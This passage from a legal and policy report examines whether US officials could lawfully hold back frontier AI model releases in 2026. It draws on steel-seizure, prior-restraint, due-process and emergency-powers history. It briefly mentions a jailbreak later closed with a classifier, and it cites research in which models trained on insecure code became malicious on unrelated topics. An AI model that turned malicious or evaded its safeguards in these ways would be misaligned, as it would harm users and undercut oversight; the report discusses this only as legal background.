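OpenAI's case is mixed on these points. Nobody has published the officials' exact words, and no report mentions an explicit threat. OpenAI described a request and said the government supported a broad launch if further testing raised no concerns. The two White House offices also do not administer export controls. But the Rhode Island commission could not prosecute anyone either, and officials hardly needed to mention what might happen if OpenAI refused, because the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models offline less than two weeks before Axios reported the request.

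The Center for American Progress concludes from this sequence that the programme is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, similarly calls the executive order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The timing makes their inference reasonable, but a judge would want evidence of why OpenAI agreed. Altman's remark to staff is consistent with OpenAI fearing an order, but also with it thinking cooperation would be faster or sharing some of the officials' concerns about its model.

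*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, so a developer relying on them would also have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech. The government would answer that it wanted to prevent cyberattacks, not silence an opinion. That purpose would distinguish the case from *Vullo*, where the regulator allegedly targeted a group for its views, but less clearly from *Bantam Books*, where officials said they were protecting children.

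The legality of the threatened order also matters. If the Commerce Department can lawfully require a licence for foreign access to GPT-5.6, officials can reasonably offer to accept a short delay from OpenAI instead. Regulators routinely settle disputes this way. If the department has no such power, the request lets the government use pressure to get something it could not order. No court has decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so neither side can be sure whether the department has this power.

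### Why a developer may choose not to sue

OpenAI had little to gain from a lawsuit over a delay that lasted about two weeks. A court might have taken longer than that to hear the first motion. The company would also have been fighting officials whose support it wanted for the broad launch and would need for later models and its Pentagon contracts. Anthropic's long dispute with the Pentagon showed how much a bad relationship with the government can hurt a company. A lawsuit could also force a developer to disclose internal assessments of how dangerous its model is.

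Even a company that wins its case may get little. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ended the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo, finding that the law in 2018 had not been clear enough to make her personally liable. A developer could ask for an injunction instead, but a court may have nothing left to block once officials drop their request.

Third parties can sometimes sue. The publishers, not the distributor that had complied, brought the *Bantam Books* case, and the NRA sued over pressure on its insurers. A business shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview could try something similar, but it would have to overcome *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. OpenAI's customers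 would have better evidence that the government caused the limited launch, because the company publicly said so. They would still need to show that another delay was likely to affect them.

The Administrative Procedure Act is less useful against a request than against most orders. It generally allows a challenge only to final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences, and an agency can argue that a request has none. Judges also normally review an agency's decision on the record of evidence behind it, and a request made by phone may leave no such record.

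Public records may not fill the gap, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts classified material and confidential business information, which would cover much of what a developer shows the NSA. The Act also does not apply to White House staff whose only job is to advise the president. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has shared information about models' capabilities with the public. The new process, however, depends on the NSA's classified test. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind a result.

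The public learned about the GPT-5.6 hold because OpenAI announced it and people inside the company talked to reporters. A developer that had not announced a launch date could agree to the same delay without anyone outside noticing. Later officials could then cite a series of such agreements as established practice, although no judge had examined one.

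## Constitutional limits, and how fast courts can enforce them

If a developer refuses to delay a model and the government orders it to, the developer can challenge the order in court. It can argue that the president had no power to issue the order or that the order violates the company's constitutional rights. Courts have ruled against presidents on both grounds. But the government lifted the June 2026 order after 18 days, and courts have usually taken longer than that to end an unlawful restraint.

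### The steel seizure

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because he feared that a steelworkers' strike would leave the army short of weapons. He issued the order a few hours before the strike was due to begin, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

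Congress had already provided a way to delay strikes, an 80-day cooling-off period under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but Truman refused to use it because he had opposed the law, as the American Institute in Taiwan's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer* explains. The government relied instead on emergency powers that it said the Constitution gave the president. Its lawyer told the trial judge, David Pine, that courts could not control those powers, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

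The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found no basis for the seizure in either. Two statutes let the government take private property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and said the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, was too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. The Court did not accept this as a reason to act without a statute.

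### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote his own opinion, which lawyers now use as the standard guide to presidential power. He sorted a president's actions by what Congress had said about them:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, and he normally loses only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
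- **Congress has said nothing.** The president has to rely on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result may depend on how urgent events are.
- **Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

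A hold counts as authorised if a statute covers it. An export order that stopped Anthropic from sending weights to a foreign data centre would probably qualify, as would IEEPA sanctions against a foreign developer. The government would argue that the June 2026 letter qualifies too. But if a foreigner's use of a hosted model is not an export, the export statute does not authorise the letter, and the president would have to defend it under his own constitutional powers.

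Congress has not specifically addressed whether a president may order a Californian company to postpone a release to Americans. A president who did so would cite his role as commander in chief, and his case would be stronger during a cyberattack than before an ordinary launch. Even then, the steel ruling would count heavily against him, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument that Truman made about a domestic industry during a war.

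Other holds would conflict with limits Congress has written. If weights are informational materials, an IEEPA order blocking their export would breach the Berman Amendment. A DPA order controlling a material's civilian distribution would breach Title I if the president had not found the material scarce. Congress can also oppose a power by refusing to grant it. In 1947 it rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants during labour disputes, and several justices counted this against Truman. Congress has not voted down a comparable power over AI models.

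Justice Felix Frankfurter added that long practice can affect how courts read the president's powers. Dickinson's *Protecting the U.S. National Security State from a Rogue President* explains that a president can gain authority by acting repeatedly without objection. A tradition of restraint, however, can count against him. Frankfurter wanted a practice that was systematic, unbroken and known to Congress, and he thought three comparable seizures in 1941 were too few. The June order and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 would not be enough either, though several years of unchallenged holds might be.

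### Prior restraint

A hold can violate the First Amendment even if Congress has authorised it. If releasing a model is speech, an order to delay the release is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops the speech before publication. Courts have presumed such orders unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper.

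In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Two days later the government persuaded a judge to halt the series. The Supreme Court lifted the restraint on 30 June by six votes to three, holding in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not justified it.

The test that lawyers usually quote from the Pentagon Papers case comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion. He would have allowed a restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats this as the Court's own standard, but only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion.

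The government did better in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked it. He thought a mistaken ban would seriously harm free speech, but that publication might contribute to a nuclear war if he was wrong to allow it. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out. The government had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case.

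The magazine appealed. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on Warren's decision, so it does not bind other judges.

A government that wanted to hold back a frontier model would cite Judge Warren's ruling. Mark and Scher doubted that speculative risks would justify doing so. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated an AI system's destructive potential as nuclear tests had demonstrated the bomb's. Officials could now point to Mythos 5's skill at hacking, but they would still need to show what harm a particular release would cause, and how soon. Anthropic's finding that other models could identify the same vulnerabilities would weaken their case, as the letter published in the Press Connection weakened the government's case in 1979.

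In both cases, the government had to persuade a judge before it could stop publication. A Commerce Department letter restricts the developer immediately, and the developer has to sue to end the restriction.

The nearest precedent for software also involved export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. In 1992 the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued, and the case continued after the Commerce Department took over the rules. In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

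The judges in Bernstein's case reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. They also objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or a firm deadline. Their ruling is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before there was a new decision.

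### Whether code, weights and outputs are speech

Mark and Scher, who work at two AI safety organisations, want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models, but they expect the First Amendment to protect some of what a developer produces. They think the algorithms used to train and run a model are probably speech, because people write them in readable programming languages, teach them at universities and discuss them with colleagues, much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle. A company's private code might get less protection than academic work.

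Mark and Scher think weights are probably not speech, because nobody discusses a model's parameters one by one and the numbers are instructions for a machine rather than ideas for a person. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that computers run, and say the appeals court in Bernstein's case denied object code protection. The court actually left that question open, because the case concerned source code. The comparison is still reasonable, but the precedent supports it less than they suggest.

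A developer could answer that a language model's function cannot be separated from its expression, because its function is to produce language. Mark and Scher respond to this objection by comparing a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas to engineers but whose lift shafts are not speech. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since a building's expressive parts are easier to separate from its working parts. Developers that publish weights could add that researchers download them to study and modify, so publishing them is a form of scientific communication. That argument is harder to make because researchers still understand little of what the weights mean.

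A model's outputs have the best claim to protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as the speech of the person using the model, even though that person has less control over the result than a painter has over a brush. Readers also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign governments that had sent the mail.

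Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give speech rights to the model itself. Companies have such rights partly because they are associations of people, which a model is not. Courts have only begun to consider these questions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida heard a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. She said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

If Mark and Scher are right, an order that shuts down a hosted model restricts its users' speech, while an order against publishing weights may restrict no speech. The government would then have the most constitutional freedom to restrict published weights, but export law and IEEPA give it the least power there.

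A judge might strike down an order without deciding the constitutional question of whether a model is speech, by generously reading either of two exemptions. One is export law's exemption for widely available software, and the other is IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that both broadly reflect First Amendment values.

### What the government would have to prove

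The government can restrict speech if it has a strong enough reason and uses suitable means. Courts accept some licensing systems for expression if they include the safeguards the Supreme Court developed in cases such as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. These include clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. The June 2026 letter would do badly on this test because Lutnick gave no standard, reason or end date.

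The government needs a stronger reason for a rule that targets what someone says. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on noise in a park, has to be substantially related to an important government interest. A content-based rule has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to prove. A judge could easily find that an order delaying a model's release is content-based, because much of the help that a model gives a hacker is text. Officials would say they were regulating what the model does, not the text it produces.

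Anthropic would then have argued that a better classifier was a narrower solution than a shutdown. Conditions that require retraining raise a different problem, because training can have unexpected side effects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious on unrelated subjects. An order that dealt only with hacking might therefore change what a model tells people about other things.

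On how much evidence of harm it needs, the government would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, and did not require the government to prove that the training would lead to an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could justify restricting models that might help someone make biological weapons. But the ban left people free to speak independently about those groups, while an order withholding a model from the public would affect millions of people who have nothing to do with terrorism.

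### Due process and national-security deference

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before depriving someone of property, but the government can act first and hear objections later if the matter is urgent. Two courts applied this rule to Anthropic's designations as a supply-chain risk and reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon should have notified Anthropic before designating it a supply chain risk. She found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could have "readily dispelled" (quoted in Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). The appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that process provided afterwards was enough for the other designation, because the government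 had a legitimate need to act quickly (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026).

Anthropic could have applied Judge Lin's point to the June order. If officials had given it more than 90 minutes, it could have shown them that other models found the same flaws. The government would have cited the Washington ruling, but the judges there relied on the Pentagon having promptly explained its decision and let Anthropic contest it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lutnick's letter gave no explanation and offered no procedure except a licence application.

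A developer may have a weaker due process claim before launching a model than after. Anthropic already had customers paying for Fable 5 when the order arrived. A company that has not yet released its model might not be able to show that it has lost any property. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, partly because officials have secret information and experience that courts lack. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference, but she checked its reasons against the record. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which it could no longer defend, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Officials wrote the memorandum after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify,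 and they assumed in it that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, a claim the government later dropped. Lin also noted that officials were discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company they had called a potential saboteur, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

The Washington court deferred much more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the government's interests against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

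The June order harmed many more people, since customers around the world lost the models. A judge might still have hesitated to restore access to something officials had compared to a cyberweapon. Anthropic's most promising argument would have been the one that persuaded Lin, that the government's conduct did not match its stated fear. Comparable models stayed online, which would have supported that argument.

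### How long five restraints lasted

The table compares the June order with four earlier restraints by the dates of the orders and court rulings. The 2025 tariffs restrained trade rather than speech, but they show how long an unlawful emergency measure can last.

| Restraint | Began | First ruling against the government | Ended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 30 April 1952 (22 days) | 2 June 1952, Supreme Court ruling | 55 days |
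| Pentagon Papers (New York Times) | 15 June 1971 | 19 June 1971 (4 days) | 30 June 1971, Supreme Court ruling | 15 days |
| The Progressive | 9 March 1979 | None | 17 September 1979, government dropped the case | 192 days |
| IEEPA tariffs | 4 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 (113 days) | 20 February 2026, Supreme Court ruling | 381 days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | None | 30 June 2026, government lifted the controls | 18 days |

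The Progressive waited another 11 days, until 28 September, for the appeals court to formally cancel the injunction. The count of days for the tariffs starts with the first duties on Chinese goods. The 10% duty on goods from nearly every country began later, on 5 April 2025, and had been in force for 321 days when the Supreme Court ruled.

In each of the three cases where a trial court ruled against the government, the restraint continued during the appeal. A higher court suspended Judge Pine's order the day he issued it, and another suspended the tariff ruling a day after it was issued. The Pentagon Papers case was quick partly because the Supreme Court heard it within two weeks of the first restraint.

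Anthropic's case against the Pentagon shows how fast a trial court can act. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026 (Dayanc, 2026, *US judge rules Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic illegal*), and Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days later. If Anthropic had sued over the export order on Monday 15 June and won an injunction equally fast, the ruling would have come on 2 July, two days after the government lifted the controls.

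### Whether a short unlawful hold can achieve its aim

These dates suggest that officials can get what they want from an unlawful hold if they need only a few weeks and withdraw it before a court stops them. The June order is consistent with this. The government wanted Anthropic to fix a jailbreak, and within 18 days Anthropic had a new classifier and had promised officials earlier access to its models. No judge had ruled on Legion's lawsuit by then, and Legion dropped it.

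Once officials withdraw an order, they can ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. Judges can refuse if the government might do the same thing again, but they differ in how far they trust its assurances. In 2026, two judges considered whether to trust officials who said they had abandoned the Anti-Weaponization Fund, a planned government fund. One accepted the assurance for the time being and refused an emergency order, but warned the government not to "play possum" (Associated Press, 2026). The other worried that the fund could return in a different form, according to Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot*.

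Legion might have used the same argument. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could do this to another company such as OpenAI. But a customer that has regained access to its model has little reason to keep paying lawyers. The developer would also struggle to get compensation for lost sales, because the federal government is immune from most claims for damages.

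How much a short hold achieves depends on its purpose. If the aim is to give banks time to repair their software, the repairs last after the hold ends. If the aim is to keep a capability from attackers, the benefit lasts only until the hold ends or another developer releases a similar model. Truman's seizure of the steel mills also had a temporary effect. It kept the mills running for most of 55 days, but the workers went on strike when the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure and stayed out until late July.

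The hold fails if a judge suspends it within days and no higher court intervenes. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, normally for up to 14 days with one possible extension. The developer must show that the hold would cause it irreparable harm, and lost revenue alone often does not count. The steel companies asked for a restraining order on the night of the seizure, and a judge refused the next day. A developer has a better chance if releasing a model counts as speech, because courts generally treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm.

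Advance notice also helps the developer. Trump announced his 2020 restrictions on WeChat and TikTok 45 days before they were due to begin, and the injunctions came in time to keep both apps in American app stores. The June 2026 letter gave Anthropic no such notice. The company could have ignored the letter and argued in its defence that the letter was unlawful, but that argument was untested, and its executives would have risked prison if it failed.

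A restraining order matters more to both sides when the developer plans to publish the model's weights. If a judge suspends a hold on a hosted model, the government can reimpose it after winning an appeal. But a developer that plans to publish the weights can upload them within minutes of the judge's decision, and a later ruling for the government would come too late. A judge may therefore keep the hold in place until the courts have settled whether it is lawful, as Judge Warren did with the hydrogen bomb article. So a hold on publishing weights could end within days or last many months, even if the government eventually lost.

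## How emergency powers passed from one government to the next

The Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic in June 2026, but the law behind the order did not change, so a later government can use it for something else. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to cut off trade with Germany and its allies, but over six decades presidents also used it to close American banks, restrict investment abroad and defend a tax on imports. In 2025 President Trump based his tariffs on wording that Congress had copied from that act into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

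### From enemy property to American banks

Congress passed the 1917 act in October, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The act barred Americans from trading with the enemy and let the government take over enemy property in the United States. Section 5(b) let the president regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign currency, exports of gold and some transfers of credit, but expressly excluded credit for business done wholly inside the country. In 1918 Congress extended the section to cover the hoarding of gold and currency.

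By early March 1933, frightened depositors were withdrawing their money from banks across the country. President Hoover, in his last days in office, considered closing the banks under section 5(b), but his attorney general doubted that this wartime power still applied. Franklin Roosevelt used it on 6 March, two days after his inauguration, although the country was at peace and most of the depositors were Americans. He declared a national emergency and closed every bank for four days, relying on the section's words about hoarding.

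Congress supplied the missing authority on 9 March. The Emergency Banking Act "approved and confirmed" the president's actions since 4 March, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It also amended section 5(b) to cover domestic banking and to apply in any national emergency the president declared. Roosevelt extended the bank closure the same day. In August he issued an order barring private ownership of gold coins and bullion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers*. Americans could not freely own gold bullion again until the end of 1974.

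The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 was aimed at foreign enemies, but within 16 years it had become a peacetime power over the domestic economy. Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks in March 1933, although the country was not at war, and three days later Congress amended the act to allow such peacetime use permanently.

### Nixon's import surcharge

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Congress widened section 5(b) again, letting the president regulate the "importation" of any property in which a foreign country or national had an interest. Between 1945 and the early 1970s, the act became the main basis for Cold War sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019). In 1968 President Johnson used it to limit American companies' investment abroad, because too many dollars were leaving the country.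 He relied on the emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War.

On 15 August 1971 President Nixon declared an emergency over the balance of payments and put a 10% surcharge on many imports. He wanted Japan and West Germany to raise the value of their currencies, which would make American goods more competitive. According to the Congressional Research Service, his advisers saw the surcharge as an essential negotiating tactic. Nixon removed it on 20 December, two days after announcing a currency agreement.

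Nixon's proclamation cited two trade statutes and did not mention the 1917 act. After importers sued, the government argued for the first time that section 5(b) authorised the surcharge. A specialised appeals court agreed in 1975, in *United States v. Yoshida International*. The court stressed how limited the surcharge had been. It had lasted about four months, and exemptions had reduced its effective rate to 4.8%.

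Congress had meanwhile created a narrower power for the same problem. The Trade Act of 1974 lets a president impose an import surcharge to address a balance-of-payments deficit, but caps it at 15% and 150 days.

### The reforms of 1976 and 1977

The Vietnam War led Congress to examine emergency powers as a group. In 1970 Senator Frank Church tried to cut off money for Nixon's expansion of the war into Cambodia. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird warned that the Pentagon could pay for ground operations under the Feed and Forage Act, according to The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*. That Civil War law let the cavalry buy feed for its horses if money ran out while Congress was away.

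Church later co-chaired the Senate committee that began investigating emergency powers in 1973. The committee listed 470 powers that Congress had granted over half a century of crises and never revoked. It found four emergencies still in force: Roosevelt's over the banks, which had reopened 40 years earlier; Truman's over Korea; and two of Nixon's, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971.

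Congress cancelled the powers based on those declarations in 1976. In 1977 it limited section 5(b) to wartime and passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. A House committee explained that successive presidents had turned the section "into something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917".

IEEPA kept much of the 1941 wording, including "regulate" and "importation", but required an unusual threat from abroad. It also left out the power over purely domestic transactions, which Roosevelt had used against the banks and which a president would need to stop a Californian developer from serving Americans. The 1917 act still grants that power, but only in wartime, and it defines a war as beginning when Congress declares it.

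Congress also let existing programmes continue under the old act. The embargo on Cuba, which President Kennedy imposed in 1962, still relies on it.

### The tariffs of 2025

For 48 years, presidents used IEEPA to impose sanctions but never tariffs. In 2025, Trump used it to impose tariffs over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The president's trade policy had changed by then, though Congress had not changed the relevant wording of the law.

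The government defended the tariffs partly by citing Nixon. It argued that Congress knew about the *Yoshida* ruling when it copied "regulate" and "importation" into IEEPA, and so must have meant to include tariffs. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument when it ruled against the tariffs in February 2026. The majority reasoned that one expressly limited opinion from a specialised court could not settle what the words meant. It also read the House committee's remark about 1917 as criticism of what presidents had done, "not exactly a stamp of approval".

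The three dissenters gave *Yoshida* much more weight. Nixon's surcharge lasted four months and he did not cite the act when he imposed it, but 54 years later it helped the government come within two votes of keeping tariffs on nearly every country.

### Why declared emergencies last

Congress lost its power to end an emergency without the president's signature because of an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge let him stay. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and the House voted to deport him.

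The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. It held that a congressional vote that changes people's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or veto. Resolutions ending an emergency had to pass both chambers but did not go to the president, so in 1985 Congress switched to joint resolutions, which a president can veto.

In 2019, the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. Under the original act, those votes would have ended it, but the change let Trump veto the resolution, and he did. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump revived it on his first day back in 2025.

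Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the act by 24 June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, and Trump has since declared another, over the power grid. About 51 of the 91 were still in force on that date, up from 31 in force in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019).

The oldest national emergency still in effect in June, which President Carter declared over Iran on 14 November 1979, was 46 years old. Trump (2025) continued it for another year, saying that relations with Iran had not returned to normal and that the United States was still carrying out the 1981 agreements that freed the American hostages.

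A president needs only a short notice to renew an emergency, while ending one can lift sanctions or release frozen assets that the president may want to use in bargaining. Emergencies under IEEPA last nearly nine years on average, according to The Conference Board. Some continue after losing most of their use. In August 2025, Trump renewed the emergency that had once kept the export regulations in force, seven years after Congress replaced most of what it supported. In March 2026, he renewed the trade-deficit emergency, a month after the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs based on it.

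About 40 of the 91 emergencies have ended, however, nearly all because a president revoked them or let them lapse. President George H. W. Bush ended the one over apartheid South Africa in 1991, and President George W. Bush ended the one over Sierra Leone's diamonds in 2004. Congress has ended only the COVID-19 emergency, through a resolution that President Biden signed.

A president can expand or narrow the use of an inherited emergency without declaring a new one. President Obama, for example, declared a cyber emergency to impose sanctions on hackers and extended it to election interference in December 2016. Trump used it in January 2021 to plan identity checks on cloud companies' foreign customers, and Biden later relied on it for his AI order. In June 2025 Trump narrowed its sanctions so that they apply only to foreigners.

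### How practice becomes precedent

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court relied partly on Justice Frankfurter's point in the steel case that long practice can add to a president's powers. The case came out of the first emergency under IEEPA. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was suing Iran for about $3.4 million over work on a nuclear power project. In January 1981, the day before President Reagan took office, Carter agreed to stop such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal in order to free the American hostages. Reagan carried out the agreement.

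The Supreme Court found that IEEPA let the president cancel court orders against Iranian assets and move the assets abroad, but not suspend lawsuits against Iran. The Court upheld the suspension anyway, because presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments since 1799. Congress had passed laws to support the practice and never objected to it.

In *Dames & Moore*, the justices wrote that they were deciding only the case before them, and the 2026 tariff ruling called that decision "exceedingly narrow". Private requests to AI developers would be poor evidence that Congress had acquiesced, because Congress would not have heard about them.

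Lawyers inside the executive branch can set their own precedents. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions on what the president may lawfully do, and agencies treat them as binding. The office cites its earlier opinions and the conduct of earlier presidents, and it keeps many opinions secret. Several administrations can therefore rely on a legal theory before a judge examines it.

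As Roosevelt's attorney general in 1941, Robert Jackson publicly defended the seizure of an aircraft factory during a strike. In 1952 Truman's lawyers cited that episode to defend his seizure of the steel mills. Jackson, by then a Supreme Court justice, replied that his past advocacy for a president did not bind him as a judge.

Jackson had given his best-known warning about precedent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, had refused to leave his home when the army removed people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The Court upheld his conviction six to three. Jackson wrote in dissent that an unlawful military order lasts only as long as the emergency, but that once judges approve it, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need.

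No later government has removed American citizens from their homes because of their ancestry. A judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and Congress apologised to the survivors in 1988. In 2018 the Supreme Court said its *Korematsu* decision had been gravely wrong from the start. But the same ruling upheld Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority was repeating *Korematsu*'s reasoning.

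No court has approved the June 2026 order, so it is not yet the kind of precedent that Jackson feared.

### Powers left unused and uses that courts stopped

Some alarming powers are never used before Congress repeals them. The Emergency Detention Act of 1950 allowed the president, during a war or insurrection, to detain people he thought would probably spy or commit sabotage. The government prepared camps, but no president invoked the act, and Nixon signed its repeal in September 1971.

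Presidents also turn down requests from their own side. In 2022 members of Congress and environmental groups pressed Biden to declare a climate emergency, which press reports suggested he might use to ban oil exports. A House measure supporting the idea had 62 cosponsors, according to *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), a report by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group. Biden never declared the emergency. The foundation still predicts that the next president will "almost certainly expand" the powers he or she inherits, which is too confident given its own example of Biden.

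In two pandemic cases, a president continued his predecessor's use of an emergency power until a court stopped him. In one, the Trump administration banned many evictions in September 2020 under a 1944 public health law. Biden extended the ban, and the Supreme Court ended it in August 2021.

The other case began with the HEROES Act of 2003, which Congress passed during the Iraq War mainly to help soldiers with student loans. It also covers people harmed financially by a national emergency. Trump's education secretary used it in 2020 to pause loan repayments, and Biden continued the pause. In 2022 Biden tried to cancel much of the debt under the same act, but the Supreme Court blocked him the next year, before the cancellation took effect. The eviction ban, by contrast, had protected tenants at their landlords' expense for most of a year before the courts ended it.

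### How four states limited their governors

State legislatures reacted to the pandemic faster than Congress had reacted to Roosevelt. The Cato Institute gives four examples of states that restricted their governors' emergency powers:

- **Michigan.** In October 2020 the state's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law under which a governor could extend an emergency indefinitely. The legislature had passed the law after a race riot in Detroit, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer had used it to keep pandemic restrictions in place without the legislature's consent.
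- **Pennsylvania.** In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. They also let the legislature end one by a simple majority, without the governor's agreement.
- **Kentucky.** In February 2021 the legislature overrode the governor's veto and limited most of his emergency orders to 30 days without its approval.
- **Ohio.** In March 2021 the legislature overrode a veto and limited emergencies to 90 days unless it extends them. It can also vote to end one after 30 days.

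Pennsylvania's voters gave their legislature the kind of veto that Congress lost in *Chadha*. They could do so because *Chadha* rests on the federal Constitution's rules for passing laws, which do not apply to state legislatures.

The Cato Institute argues that these reforms were reactive and "unnecessarily partisan" because they came only after governors had used the powers. They were reactive, but Ohio is an exception to the charge of partisanship, because a Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor.

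Congress took 43 years to end Roosevelt's emergency, but these states acted within about 15 months of the first pandemic orders. One likely reason is that closed schools and shops affected almost every voter, whereas few people notice when a president renews sanctions on Belarus. In December 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved a bill to end national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them, but neither chamber passed it.

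### What the record can show

Emergency orders are documented and often challenged in court, but a president who considers using a power and decides against it may leave no record. Historians know about Hoover's hesitation in 1933 because Roosevelt acted days later, and about Biden's in 2022 because campaigners had pressed him in public. There were probably many other refusals that nobody recorded, so a list of famous cases makes reuse look more common than it is.

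The Trading with the Enemy Act is also weak evidence of how often later governments reuse emergency powers, because it is famous for the new uses presidents kept finding for it. A fairer test would count how many of the 470 powers on the 1973 committee's list were used by a later government for a new purpose. Even that count would need careful interpretation, since some powers go unused only because the crisis they were meant for never comes.

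The famous cases still show that emergency powers are reused, including by the other party, and that the new purpose can be very different from the original one, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a particular power is to be reused. They also show that executives did not expand these powers alone, since Congress widened section 5(b) in 1918, 1933 and 1941. Only one president relied on the section for tariffs, and his lawyers came up with that justification after he had imposed them.

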